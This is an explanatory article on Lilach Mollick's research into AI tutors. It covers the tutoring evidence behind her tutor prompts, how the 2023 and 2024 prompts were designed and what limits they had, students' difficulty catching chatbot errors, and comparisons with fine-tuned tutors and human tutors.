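# Lilach Mollick on AI Tutors: Promise, Limits and Design Requirements

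## Lilach Mollick's work and the case for tutoring every student

Lilach Mollick is an education researcher at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, where she studies how teachers can use artificial intelligence (AI). She argues that AI could bring tutoring to students who have never had a tutor, but only if someone who knows how to teach instructs the chatbot first. Without those instructions, a chatbot tends to explain and give answers when it should make the student think.

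Mollick holds a doctorate in education and a master's degree in professional writing from New York University. She was previously director of pedagogy at Wharton Interactive, which makes teaching games and simulations, according to its staff profile *Lilach Mollick*. She later co-founded Wharton's Generative AI Labs, where researchers and developers build AI prototypes for work and learning. The Wharton Generative AI Lab once listed her as co-director with Ethan Mollick, and Wharton Generative AI Labs now lists her as co-founder and senior research fellow.

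Mollick's approach to AI grew largely out of her earlier work on games that let students rehearse things that are hard to practise in real life, such as negotiating or pitching to an investor. In *AI Hype and Reality in Education with Ethan and Lilach Mollick*, an interview by Sarlin and Kornell from around mid-2024, she said the games had required software developers, instructional designers and fiction writers. The team wanted games that adapted to each player, but the technology limited them. When ChatGPT appeared, she recalled, they saw that a single set of written instructions could do 60 to 65 percent of what they had been building by hand.

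Lilach Mollick has written almost all her work on AI in teaching with Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies innovation and entrepreneurship, so the arguments in those papers belong to both of them. Evidence of her individual views comes mostly from interviews. His book *Co-Intelligence* and his solo essays are evidence only of his own views.

The software is a large language model, an AI system that is trained on a great deal of text and replies to whatever text a user gives it. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. A prompt is the written instructions a user gives the model. A teacher can change how the model behaves without writing code, for example by typing "ask one question at a time and do not give the answer". A default chatbot is one that a student uses without any instructions on how to teach, while an AI tutor is a language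 model that someone has instructed or trained to teach through dialogue. Both can confabulate, which means producing plausible but false statements.

In the interview with Sarlin and Kornell, Mollick said that the default chatbot might get the facts right, but that its explanation doesn't account for what the student already knows and "doesn't push the student to co construct knowledge". The phrase "co construct knowledge" comes from research on human tutoring, and the rest of her position depends on it.

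### What a tutor does

In *Assigning AI*, Mollick and Mollick (2023) argue that a tutor helps mainly by getting the student to make an effort, pay close attention and connect new material to old, rather than by explaining things well. They draw on a 2001 study of human tutoring by the cognitive scientist Michelene Chi and colleagues. The student learns by producing explanations, examples and answers instead of reading them. For example, a student who reads that higher prices reduce demand may find the sentence obvious and remember little of it. If a tutor asks why a café lost customers after raising its prices, and then why the petrol station next door raised its prices without losing customers, the student has to recall the idea, apply it and notice where it needs refining.

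Mollick and Mollick (2022), in *New Modes of Learning Enabled by AI Chatbots*, point out that students who listen to a good explanation often feel that they understand, but that this feeling is a poor guide to whether they have learned anything. They connect it to the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to believe they can explain how a fridge or a car engine works until someone asks them to. A chatbot that writes fluent explanations on request could easily strengthen this illusion.

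*Assigning AI* cites Rod Roscoe and Chi's 2007 review as showing that effective tutors get students to generate their own responses, but the review is about what peer tutors themselves learn from explaining and asking questions. It supports the general principle that explaining benefits the person who does it, and it fits assignments in which a student teaches the AI. It is less direct evidence about students who are being tutored, for whom the 2001 study is the better source.

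Two other ideas, retrieval practice and scaffolding, recur in the Mollicks' papers. Retrieval practice means recalling material from memory, which strengthens later recall, so a quiz helps students learn as well as measuring what they know. Scaffolding is temporary help, such as a hint or a smaller first step. In *Instructors as Innovators*, Mollick and Mollick (2024) stress that a tutor should withdraw this help as the student improves. The tutor therefore has to judge continually how much the student can do alone, and must sometimes withhold an answer it could easily give.

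### How much tutoring adds

Researchers usually report the benefit of tutoring as an effect size in standard deviations, which measure how widely test scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of *d* standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to percentile 100 × Φ(*d*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gain of 0.25 moves the student to about the 60th percentile, and a gain of 0.8 to about the 79th.

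In their 2023 paper, the Mollicks base their claim that tutoring works on *Accelerating Student Learning with High-Dosage Tutoring*, a 2021 policy brief by Robinson, Kraft and colleagues. High-dosage tutoring means frequent sessions, typically three or more a week, with one tutor and at most three or four students. The brief reports a review of randomised controlled trials, which assign students by chance to tutoring or a comparison group. In these trials, tutoring added roughly three to 15 months of learning. In 15 larger programmes, each serving 500 to 7,000 students, the average effect was 0.25 standard deviations.

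Their 2024 paper also cites a 2011 review by the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn, who compared human tutors with several kinds of tutoring software. The psychologist Benjamin Bloom had earlier estimated that good human tutoring raised results by about two standard deviations, enough to lift an average student to the 98th percentile. The Hechinger Report noted that VanLehn's figure was far lower, at 0.79 standard deviations. The table takes its comparisons with no tutoring from a later talk by VanLehn (2012) and its figure for human tutors from *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a University of Pennsylvania teaching page on the review.

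| Type of tutoring | What it responds to | Effect against no tutoring | An average student moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based software | The final answer | 0.31 | 62nd percentile |
| Step-based software | Each step of the solution | 0.76 | 78th percentile |
| Substep-based software | The reasoning behind each step | 0.40 | 66th percentile |
| Human tutor | Anything the student says or does | 0.79 | 79th percentile |

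The rows are not a strict ranking because they summarise different numbers of comparisons, with 165 for answer-based software but only 28 for step-based and 26 for substep-based. VanLehn interpreted the results as showing that human, step-based and substep-based tutoring are about equally effective and that all three beat answer-based software. This went against the common belief that more frequent interaction always makes tutoring better. Most of the benefit seems to come once the tutor responds to the student's working and not just the final answer.

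A good tutor can help students a lot, though much less than Bloom reported, and ordinary programmes help less still. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, pooled 265 randomised trials. Among large American programmes that aimed to raise standardised test scores, the effects were a third to a half as large as in the full sample. Kraft told Education Week (2025) that this is partly because large programmes tend to assign more students to each tutor and provide less tutoring time per student.

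### The argument from cost

The case for AI tutoring starts from these results. Tutoring works, but it is expensive and few students get it. Software that can hold a conversation and adapt to the student might supply it for much less. In the mid-2024 interview, Mollick described schooling as a system built on constraints, above all the number of students each teacher has to serve. She saw AI as a possible way of "giving everyone a mentor, a tutor, a role player".

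The expense is easy to document. Kraft and Falken (2021), in *A Blueprint for Scaling Tutoring and Mentoring Across Public Schools*, proposed using high-school students, college students and recent graduates as tutors. Even with that inexpensive workforce, they estimated that a targeted national programme would cost between $5 billion and $16 billion a year. Tutoring every child in an American public school would cost about $1,000 per student, or $50 billion, according to Chalkbeat (2020), which is close to what the federal government spends on schools each year. (The Mollicks' 2024 paper cites this blueprint as evidence that high-dosage tutoring improves outcomes. It is mainly a plan with a budget, and the brief they cited in 2023 supports the point better.)

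Schools in the United States expanded tutoring after the pandemic, which somewhat qualifies the claim that few students get it. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Five Years of Tutoring Research* reports that 42 percent of public schools offered high-dosage tutoring in 2024–25. But a school that offers it may tutor only a handful of its students. Steinberg's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring* put the share of students who receive it at about 10 percent.

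Software that can converse cheaply can't necessarily tutor, so the case for it needs evidence that software can reproduce what makes human tutoring work. VanLehn's results are encouraging, since step-based software came very close to human tutors. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) reviewed 50 evaluations and found that the median system raised scores by 0.66 standard deviations, although the gains depended heavily on whether the test was local or standardised. But those systems drew their hints and feedback from databases of expert knowledge about the problems they taught. A language model can talk about nearly any subject but has no such database, and it may praise a wrong step or make up a rule. The older results therefore show that software can tutor well, but they leave open whether language models can.

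Besides conversation, human tutoring also gives students a timetable and a familiar adult, which get them to turn up. Robinson and colleagues recommend keeping the same tutor over time, and they report that programmes held during the school day have roughly twice the effect of those held outside it. When American districts offered free online tutoring on demand after the pandemic, most students never used it, and those furthest behind were often the least likely to, according to the National Student Support Accelerator. A free AI tutor that students may open when they like is more like those services than a daily session with a person. In *Tutoring*, a research review that cites work up to 2026, Loeb and Robinson still judge human tutoring the most reliable way to raise achievement. They worry that schools will use technology to remove the relationships that keep students engaged.

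Tutoring software can be worth having even if it does not match a good human tutor, because a student with no prospect of a tutor would otherwise study alone. Software also avoids one of the problems that weaken large tutoring programmes, since students do not have to share a tutor as enrolment grows. Mollick told Sarlin and Kornell that a well-prompted model is "not as good as, but more like a good teacher".

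### Two papers before the AI tutor

The Mollicks' first paper on AI in teaching is dated 12 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when much of the discussion in education was about cheating and unreliable answers. Its three assignments use that unreliability to teach. In each one, the chatbot produces something flawed and the student has to find out what is wrong with it. The Mollicks asked AI to tutor students only in later work.

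The first assignment concerns transfer, the ability to use an idea outside the setting in which one learned it. The student asks the chatbot to illustrate a concept in three different scenes, ranks them from most to least correct and defends the ranking in writing. The paper's example is the Abilene paradox, in which a group agrees on a course of action that most of its members privately oppose. ChatGPT defined the paradox correctly at the end of its story, but the story did not fit, because its aliens quarrel openly over where to land and never decide. To explain the mismatch, a student has to know what the concept requires, not just recite its definition.

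In the second assignment, the chatbot writes an essay and the student acts as its teacher, asking for corrections and better evidence over several drafts. The third targets the illusion of explanatory depth. The student asks the chatbot for the steps in a process, then adds at least one, removes at least one and explains the changes. When asked how to earn a PhD, the chatbot left out the dissertation proposal and treated an often optional entrance exam as a standard requirement.

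All of these assignments involve active construction, with students correcting the chatbot's work. The Mollicks acknowledge a limit to this approach, which is that students need some grounding in the topic before they can spot the errors. A better model would make fewer errors, and the first assignment allows for that by requiring a student who finds all three scenes plausible to pick one and show how it demonstrates every aspect of the concept. The Mollicks called the assignments a first attempt and reported no classroom results.

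In the paper of 16 March 2023 the teacher uses the AI and the students may never see it. Mollick and Mollick (2023), in *Using AI to Implement Effective Teaching Strategies in Classrooms*, chose five techniques that research supports but that busy teachers often skip because the preparation takes too long:

- giving many varied examples of a concept
- explaining it in several ways
- setting frequent low-stakes tests
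- finding out what students did not understand
- distributed practice, which means returning to a topic over weeks or months

The prompt for low-stakes tests, for example, tells the model that it creates diagnostic quizzes and has it ask the teacher what the quiz should test and who will take it. The model then writes multiple-choice questions that go beyond facts, with wrong options plausible enough to tempt a student who half understands, and adds an answer key with explanations. For distributed practice, another prompt has the model ask for the course schedule, write three quizzes that mix new topics with earlier ones, and advise the teacher on when to use each. To find out what a class has missed, the teacher pastes in the students' comments and asks the model for the three points they found most important and the three that confused them.

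The Mollicks called AI a "force multiplier" for teachers and cited good evidence for the techniques. They did not test whether quizzes written by a language model work as well as those in the original studies. A quiz with a wrong answer key gives students practice in recalling something false. As a safeguard, the teacher was to check every example, explanation and answer before it reached the class. The AI tutor prompt they published in June 2023 removed that safeguard, because the tutor talks to the student directly and no teacher reads each reply first.

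## The first tutor prompt, 2023

In *Assigning AI*, published in June 2023, Mollick and Mollick turned to assignments in which students themselves work with AI. They proposed seven roles for it: mentor, tutor, coach, teammate, student, simulator and tool. In a post about the paper, Ethan Mollick called tutoring the riskiest and potentially most transformative use.

The tutor prompt is about 320 words long. The Mollicks wanted it to help any student study any topic, so it names no subject, course or textbook. A student starts the conversation by pasting the prompt into a chatbot.

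### What each instruction is for

The prompt first tells the model to act as an upbeat, encouraging tutor who explains ideas and asks questions. It then tells the model to ask one question at a time and wait for an answer after each of its opening questions. A language model writes its whole reply in one go, so without this rule it can easily put every question into its first message. The student may then answer only one of them.

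The tutor first asks about the topic, the student's level and what the student already knows. The level is only a rough guide. When the Mollicks demonstrated the prompt in *AI 101 for Teachers*, a 2023 video series from the education non-profit Code.org, they warned that the model was not good at telling a 10th grader from an 11th grader. The question about prior knowledge is more useful, because it gives the tutor something to build on and makes the student recall the subject before reading anything about it.

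The model should then offer explanations, examples and analogies that suit those answers. But under the next instructions, it should withhold immediate answers and solutions, ask leading questions and have students explain their thinking. These instructions draw on the research on active construction, but the prompt doesn't specify how much the tutor should explain before it asks a question. A model could comply by writing four paragraphs of explanation and adding one question at the end, in which case the student would spend most of the session reading.

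If the student struggles or gets something wrong, the tutor should ask them to do just part of the task, or remind them of the goal and give a hint. This is scaffolding, although the prompt has no instruction to reduce the hints as the student improves, only to offer praise and show excitement. The tutor should also try to end its replies with a question, so that the student has to keep producing ideas rather than just accept an explanation.

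Under the Mollicks' prompt, the tutor should end the conversation only after the student has shown understanding by explaining the concept in their own words or giving examples. In the video, Lilach Mollick explained that a very simple tutor prompt, such as "explain this to me like I'm ten", leads the chatbot to ask whether the student has understood, but students' judgement of their own learning is "inherently flawed".

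That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a student who explains a topic minutes after reading the tutor's explanation, with it still on the screen, may only be paraphrasing. The prompt also includes no spaced retrieval practice, unlike the quiz prompt for teachers in the Mollicks' March 2023 paper. In his post, Ethan Mollick wrote that the AI could not string topics or practice together coherently. A student who wanted to revisit a topic would have to remember to come back and ask.

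### An example

In an invented example, a student asks a default chatbot what opportunity cost is. The chatbot replies that it is the value of the best alternative a person gives up when making a choice, such as the wages one could have earned during an evening at a concert, and offers more examples. The answer is correct and arrives in seconds. The student only has to read it and decide whether it makes sense.

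Now suppose she pastes in the Mollicks' prompt first. The tutor asks for her topic, her level and what she knows already, and she says that opportunity cost has something to do with prices. After a short explanation, the tutor describes a free concert on an evening when she could have worked a shift for $60, and asks what going to the concert costs her. She says it costs nothing, because the ticket was free. The tutor doesn't correct her, but asks how much more money she would have had if she had skipped the concert. She sees that the concert costs her $60. The tutor then adds a babysitting job at the same time for $40 and asks whether the cost is now $100. She has to work out that she couldn't have done both jobs, so the cost is still $60. Finally, she explains the idea in her own words and gives an example, that a year at college costs her a year's wages as well as the fees.

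| Mental work | Default chatbot | Prompted tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling what she already knows | Nobody does it | The student, before the explanation |
| Applying the idea to a case | The chatbot | The student |
| Finding the mistake about free tickets | Nobody does it | The student, after a hint |
| Thinking of a new example | The chatbot | The student |
| Judging whether she understands | The student | The tutor, from what she writes |

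The tutor takes much longer, which wastes time if the student only needs the definition. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how teachers' chatbots go wrong, counts it as a failure when a chatbot asks probing questions about a definition the student only needs to look up. The example also depends on the model following the prompt and getting the economics right, neither of which was certain in 2023.

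### Limits in 2023 and in 2026

Mollick and Mollick called their seven approaches "largely untested" and told teachers to find out by trial and error what worked in their own classrooms. They considered confabulation a problem in every role, but most serious when the AI is a tutor and least serious when it plays a student. Students learn a tutor's mistakes along with the rest of the lesson, but when the AI plays the student, their task is to judge its explanations, as in the 2022 assignments, so a mistake gives them something to correct. The Mollicks still thought the tutor might be worth using in class, because many people were already learning from AI and could at least find out its limits there.

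The model also followed its instructions inconsistently, sometimes asking several questions at once or leaving out the analogy. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, was the only one that ran the paper's prompts consistently, through either the paid version of ChatGPT or Microsoft's Bing. According to an appendix, the tutor prompt did not work with GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Bard, but the prompt that makes the AI play a student worked with all of them.

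The Mollicks also saw a substantial risk that students would use AI as a crutch and learn less, which researchers later tested in trials of plain and guided chatbots. The prompt is a weak defence against that risk. Students paste it in themselves, so they can read it, and they can open a second chat without it. The Mollicks also tell students that they are in charge and may tell the AI to move on when they are ready. That is sensible when the model gets stuck in a loop, but it also lets impatient students skip hard questions.

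Some of these technical limits have eased. Liu and colleagues examined 900 conversations, held between February 2025 and July 2026, with 35 chatbots that college teachers had set up through written instructions. Thirty of the chatbots ran on Claude models, so teachers no longer depend on GPT-4. But models still fail to follow some instructions. In 53.8 percent of conversations the chatbot skipped a step the teacher required, and in 21.1 percent it asked too many questions at once. It gave incorrect content in 10.1 percent and gave answers too early in 8.6 percent. Only eight of the 35 chatbots were meant mainly to help students learn, while the others gave information or helped with tasks, so the figures measure how well models follow teachers' instructions more than how well they tutor.

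The same researchers tried to repair ten of the chatbots by adding further instructions and a stored list of the teacher's requirements. They tested the repair on 200 college students, half of whom used the original versions. The share of conversations in which a chatbot overloaded students with questions fell from 27.7 to 1.1 percent. Skipped steps fell only from 43.9 to 32.2 percent, and premature answers rose from 6.0 to 9.8 percent. The researchers suspect that telling a chatbot to ask less makes it more likely to answer too soon. If so, better prompting can largely limit a chatbot to one question at a time, but getting it to withhold answers at the right moments is still hard.

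### Rules for teachers and students

In the paper, Mollick and Mollick ask teachers to run the tutor several times on the topic they plan to teach and to try to make it fail. The teacher can demand the answer to see whether the tutor gives it, and can make typical student mistakes to see whether the tutor detects them. In his post, Ethan Mollick added a third test, checking for wrong facts. If the tutor keeps making things up, the teacher should change the prompt, try another model or stop using it for that topic.

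This is a good test because the teacher running it knows the subject. But it covers only the teacher's own conversations, and the Mollicks warn that nobody can know what the AI will say to a particular student. Trial runs can expose a tutor that is bad at a topic, but they can miss occasional errors. Suppose that a tutor makes a factual error in a fraction *p* of its conversations, independently each time. The chance that *n* trial runs contain no error is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10 percent, close to the overall rate that Liu and colleagues found, five trial runs have a 59 percent chance of containing no errors. In a class of 30 students with one conversation each, about three would encounter an error, and the chance that at least one does is 96 percent.

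The remaining rules therefore apply to students, who should treat every explanation critically and take responsibility for their own work. In the video, Lilach Mollick said that students should at least check sources, numbers and facts against credible sources. They also hand in the whole conversation with a short reflection on how well the tutor worked, whether its information was accurate, what examples it gave and what gaps they noticed in their own knowledge. Students may opt out of AI assignments.

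The transcript is probably the most useful of these requirements, since it shows the teacher how the student reasoned as well as what the tutor said. But someone has to read 30 conversations, and by then a student may have believed a wrong rule for days. The reflection is less reliable because it depends on students noticing gaps in their own knowledge, and the Mollicks assumed when they designed the tutor that students judge their learning badly.

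OpenAI reprinted the prompt, with credit to both Mollicks, in its guide *How can educators get started with ChatGPT?* The guide warns teachers that the model may be wrong and reminds them that they are the experts, but it leaves out the rules about trial runs, the transcript and the instructions to students.

### The beginner as fact-checker

Students must check the tutor's answers, but beginners will miss errors that usually only someone who knows the subject would see. Suppose the tutor in the invented example had said that the concert costs $100 because the student gives up both the shift and the babysitting. The sum is correct, and the reasoning sounds like the definition of opportunity cost. To object, she would already have to know that only the best alternative counts, which is what she came to learn.

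Elsewhere in the paper, Mollick and Mollick allow for this problem. They recommend the AI mentor, which comments on students' work, only after students have some foundational knowledge and source texts and have been taught with examples of good work. The simulator is also for students who know something about the topic. They set no such condition for the tutor, even though they consider confabulation most dangerous in that role.

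Later research suggests that the condition matters. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Tiffany Wenting Li and her collaborators built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors, according to Stevens Institute of Technology. Most participants struggled to detect the errors even though they had reading materials and the internet. The errors they missed reduced their learning and their confidence in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental, so its estimates of harm are less reliable than those of a randomised trial, but it tested almost exactly the safeguard the Mollicks propose. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to too much trust, mental overload and a preference for short-term gains. A reminder to be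 critical directly addresses only the excessive trust.

Even students whose assignment is to find mistakes often miss them. In *VArsity* (2025), a power engineering class of 30 students examined a ChatGPT o1 solution containing three errors. Eleven students found all three and seven found none. One student first solved the problem without looking at the chatbot's answer, got the same wrong result and did not know what to do next. Working independently is normally good advice, but it doesn't expose an error when the student makes the same mistake as the chatbot.

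Some errors are much easier to catch than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, describes a model that brought birds and fish into a question about owning cats or dogs. Most students would notice that error and might learn from correcting it. The study identifies well-phrased but wrong explanations as a greater concern because they "silently" give students incorrect concepts.

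Feeling familiar with a subject may not protect a student either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, those who rated themselves as more familiar with a topic were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong, as were those who trusted it more. The participants were not being tutored, but a student may well be both trusting and overconfident after a pleasant session with an encouraging tutor.

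An AI tutor can still be useful to beginners. Human teachers also make mistakes, as the Mollicks point out in the video, and a student may gain more from an hour of explaining and answering questions than they lose from one wrong statement. But the student needs a way to check what the tutor says without already understanding the topic. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of how AI is changing the teaching of programming, recommends independent checks, such as tests, measurements and documentation, and repeated practice with output that is correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. For opportunity cost, the equivalent might be a textbook definition and a few problems whose answers the teacher has already checked.

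Teachers can also put their own knowledge into the prompt. The tutor chapter ends with directions for building a tutor for a single topic, and one step is to list common student mistakes for the model to check for. An economics teacher could write that students tend to add up all the alternatives when only the best one counts. The generic prompt has no place for that note, so the student with the concert ticket would have to rely on the model to detect the mistake without it.

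## Tutors designed by teachers, from 2024

In *Instructors as Innovators*, published in April 2024, Mollick and Mollick asked teachers to build their own tutors. The general prompt is now only a starting point, and the teacher adds what a model lacks, such as knowledge of the class and the mistakes its students usually make.

The Mollicks' reason is that generative AI models "are not built to teach". A model will explain any topic on request, but the explanation may not suit the student, and reading one does not lead to deep understanding.

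### Why default chatbots give answers

Learning to predict text does not make a language model a useful assistant, so developers train it further to shape how it behaves. This post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's replies, and the developer trains a second model to predict those judgements. The developer then uses the predictions to adjust the first model towards replies that people rate highly.

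The result depends on what those people look for. Perczel, Chow and Demszky write in *TeachLM* (2025) that developers instruct these people to give the most complete replies they can and settle the matter in few turns. Suppose a student asks why people keep buying petrol when its price rises. One reply explains the reason in full, and another asks what drivers could use instead. The full explanation looks more helpful to someone judging that single exchange, even if the question would teach the student more, because they are judging the reply and not what the student can do a week later.

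In the Google report *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) also conclude that this kind of helpfulness often conflicts with learning. Students can get homework answers without the practice the homework was meant to give them, and can come to believe they have mastered the material. The Mollicks raised the same worry about fluent explanations in 2022.

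Mollick and Mollick describe a case of this in the Integration Agent, an exercise in which students connect two topics from a course, such as hiring and company culture. They warn that the AI, "in its drive to be 'helpful,'" may give away the connection that the student should make, so the prompt tells the model not to share any connections of its own. The word "drive" is figurative and refers to an effect of post-training, which has made complete answers more likely. Tutor prompts need so many prohibitions because they have to counter tendencies like this one, which the developer trained into the model.

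### The 2024 tutor prompt

The new tutor prompt is more than twice as long as the 2023 one and much more explicit about the order of events.

| Part of the prompt | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Help the student understand a topic | Also challenge students to construct their own knowledge |
| Persona | Upbeat and encouraging | Upbeat and practical, with high expectations of the student |
| Order | Continuous text | Separate steps, with a condition for moving to the next |
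| Prohibitions | Mixed in with other instructions | Separate lists of things not to do |
| Evidence of understanding | Explaining in one's own words or giving examples | Also linking an example to the concept or applying it to a new problem |

First, the tutor asks the same opening questions as in 2023, and also why the student wants to learn the topic. It must not start explaining until the student has answered. The prompt includes a short sample of this exchange, because an example often conveys "one question at a time" to a model better than the rule alone.

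The second step begins by requiring a brief opening explanation, a limit the 2023 prompt lacked. The tutor should look up the topic, plan the session and break the material into pieces. It must not give the answer, even when the student asks. Once the student improves, the tutor asks them to explain the topic, state its underlying principles, give examples and apply it to a new case.

The last of these is the best test, because a student cannot easily apply an idea to an unfamiliar problem by paraphrasing the tutor. But the prompt is inconsistent about whether the student has to pass it. The second step lists all four tasks, while the introduction lets the tutor finish after any one of three kinds of evidence, including an explanation in the student's own words. A model could follow the introduction and stop after a good paraphrase. The new prompt still lacks spaced retrieval practice.

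### Why the tutor must not ask "Do you understand?"

The tutor must not ask whether students understand, follow or need more help, because they may not know. If a tutor had explained opportunity cost to the student with the free concert ticket and then asked whether it made sense, she could honestly have said yes while still believing the concert cost her nothing. Her mistake appeared only when she had to work out the cost.

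Models differed in how well they followed this rule. Mollick and Mollick found that GPT-4 led the student through the session and asked questions that tested understanding. Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini Advanced tended to let the student lead, and asked "Do you follow?" even when the prompt explained that students might be unable to judge their own understanding. The Mollicks said these models had less "agency". For teachers whose students used these models, they wrote a stronger rule that lists the forbidden questions and gives the reason: "The student doesn't know enough to know if they understand". The tutor should instead keep pushing the student to explain and give examples.

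*Prompt*, a Wharton web page of student exercises by Mollick and Mollick, also provides older, undated versions of the tutor for particular models. All of them discourage asking students whether they understand, so that rule predates the 2024 paper. The Gemini version has the strongest wording and includes a reminder that judging understanding is the model's job. The version for Bing and Claude lets the tutor ask two questions at once, while the GPT-4 version allows only one. A teacher who changes models may therefore have to change the prompt too, even for the same lesson.

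### Building a tutor for one class

The Mollicks created a tutor blueprint for teachers who lack the time or experience to write a tutor prompt. The blueprint is a prompt that instructs a chatbot to interview a teacher and then write a tutor prompt for that teacher's class. The chatbot plays an instructional designer and asks for one thing the teacher knows well and wants others to learn. It then asks three more questions, one at a time, about matters such as the topic's key elements and where learners get stuck.

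The chatbot combines the answers with general rules about giving hints, withholding solutions and looking for evidence of understanding. For example, if an economics teacher mentions that students tend to add up all the alternatives, the new tutor's instructions include a description of that mistake. The blueprint also bars the chatbot from mentioning learning styles, which the Mollicks call an educational myth. The chatbot must present the result as a draft and advise the teacher to try it in a new chat with a beginner in mind.

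The paper's example shows why the draft needs checking. The blueprint produced a tutor for startup pitching that lists five elements of a pitch, from the product's name to its competitive advantage, and suggests comparing a pitch to a story. But the draft omits several of the general rules. It does not forbid the tutor to give immediate answers, ask more than one question at a time or ask students whether they understand. A teacher would notice these omissions only if they already knew the rules.

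Before students use any of these prompts, Mollick and Mollick want the teacher to test them more thoroughly than in 2023. Their checks include:

- running the prompt many times, if time permits, and adding reminders about any step the tutor skips
- holding a long conversation to see whether the tutor loses track of the lesson
- arguing with the tutor or refusing to reply
- playing both a strong student and a struggling one, then asking for harder problems or more hints where needed
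- trying the model that students will actually use

When the tutor has limited knowledge of the topic, the teacher should add information before asking for anything creative. For example, a teacher can supply the facts, then ask the model for an analogy and an explanation of how it fits the concept. The Mollicks add that no prompt is guaranteed to work at any given time, and that teachers should use AI tutors "with caution", perhaps for particularly difficult concepts.

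Research that both Mollicks co-authored a year later supports the advice about repeated runs. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and a smaller version of it 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions, 100 times for each wording of the prompt. One wording began the request with "please" and another with "I order you". On some questions, this choice changed GPT-4o's share of correct answers by more than 60 percentage points. But politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, and the differences almost disappeared over the whole set.

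A teacher who rewrites a prompt and sees a better reply may therefore have improved the prompt only for that question, or may just have been lucky. The researchers could not explain why a wording suited particular questions. Some instructions did have a consistent effect. When the researchers removed the line specifying the answer's format, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right all 100 times fell by 8.6 points. They found no evidence that removing an opening line that called the model "a very intelligent assistant" noticeably changed average performance. The experiment used factual questions, not tutoring, and did not test whether a persona such as an upbeat tutor with high expectations changes how a model teaches.

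### What teachers bring to the prompt

In a mid-2024 interview with Sarlin and Kornell, Lilach Mollick argued that teachers should design AI tutors. She said a model can play a tutor without special instructions because its training data contain many examples of the role, but only "on a very superficial level". A teacher can add where students usually fail on a topic and what would show that they understand it. She had described schooling as built on constraints, and she saw earlier educational technology as similarly constrained because its makers could not tailor it to every classroom. A teacher who can build a tutor "only with words", as she roughly put it, does not have to wait for those makers to provide a suitable one.

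She also argued that teachers already have most of the skill this requires. Experts often struggle to explain a subject because they have forgotten what it was like not to know it, a problem psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Anyone who can overcome that and break a task into steps is "already good at prompting", she said, and teachers do it every day. But she did not expect them to succeed at once, because there is no instruction manual and they have to experiment for hours to learn where the AI is worse than they are. Even then, she did not expect the tutor to match a good teacher.

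Her argument is convincing about the content of prompts, since a software company is unlikely to know what a particular class finds confusing, but it is weaker about how well chatbots follow them. In the 2026 study of 35 chatbots that college teachers had set up, the chatbots skipped a required step in more than half of conversations, though a student might follow the same instructions without difficulty. Teachers who write prompts therefore need to find out where a model departs from clear instructions, which is less familiar to them than explaining a task clearly.

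The Mollicks' *AI Agents and Education* (2024) describes PitchQuest, a prototype simulation in which students practise pitching a business idea. They first watch a video lesson, then discuss their pitch with an AI mentor, present it to an AI investor and receive feedback. The instructor can follow their practice through reports. Students using the general tutor depend on the AI for their first explanation, but in PitchQuest the video covers the basics. Mollick told Sarlin and Kornell that the team published its prompts and an account of what the AI did badly so that others could build on them.

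### Can a prompt capture good teaching?

Jurenka and colleagues doubted that better instructions could solve the problem. They blamed the slow progress of AI tutoring partly on the difficulty of putting teachers' intuitions into prompts. A prompt has to state what a good tutor does, when to do it and every exception, but good teachers often cannot explain all of this. When Google tried prompting, it worked for simple behaviour, such as asking for a student's grade and choosing suitable vocabulary, but it was unreliable for subtler teaching because instructions can only partly override what a model learned in training.

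They therefore built LearnLM-Tutor by fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.0 on tutoring conversations. Models playing both tutor and student generated some of the conversations, and teachers wrote others as examples of the behaviour they wanted. They compared LearnLM-Tutor with Gemini 1.0 using a tutor prompt that they credited to the Mollicks' *Assigning AI*. They called that prompt state of the art and "externally validated", although the Mollicks had called their approaches largely untested.

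Education experts compared 189 pairs of conversations and preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four of five broad questions, including which tutor was more like an excellent human one. They had no preference on accuracy. When they rated conversations separately, its clearest advantages were in asking questions and giving the student openings to respond. Among 60 learners who had used one tutor or the other, only one of seven questions showed a statistically significant difference. LearnLM-Tutor's users were more confident that they could apply what they had learned.

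The comparison shows that training can beat one good prompt, but it doesn't show how far prompting can go. The Mollicks had found that their 2023 prompt worked consistently only with GPT-4, and their 2024 version added many of the instructions the earlier one lacked. Jurenka and colleagues report that an earlier version of their tutor far outperformed its older base model, while LearnLM-Tutor's lead over the prompted Gemini 1.0 was much smaller. Newer models follow prompts better, so a fine-tuned tutor can lose its lead when the next general model appears.

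Perczel and colleagues reached a more pessimistic view after trying to build a product. From early 2024, Polygence developed Polypilot, a GPT-4 tutor for student projects, and spent months revising its prompts in response to users. Each new situation required more instructions, and the team still could not get the model to vary its questions naturally or reliably avoid long blocks of text. By early 2025, the team had concluded that prompting could not match human tutoring. The researchers then compared general-purpose models with Polygence's human tutors.

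| Measure | Human tutors | Most general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | About 30 percent | 5 to 15 percent |
| Words each time the tutor speaks | 72 | 150 to 300 |
| Questions in a turn that contains any | 1.5 | 3 to 4 |
| Turns before the session ends | 150 to 160 | 30 to 80 |

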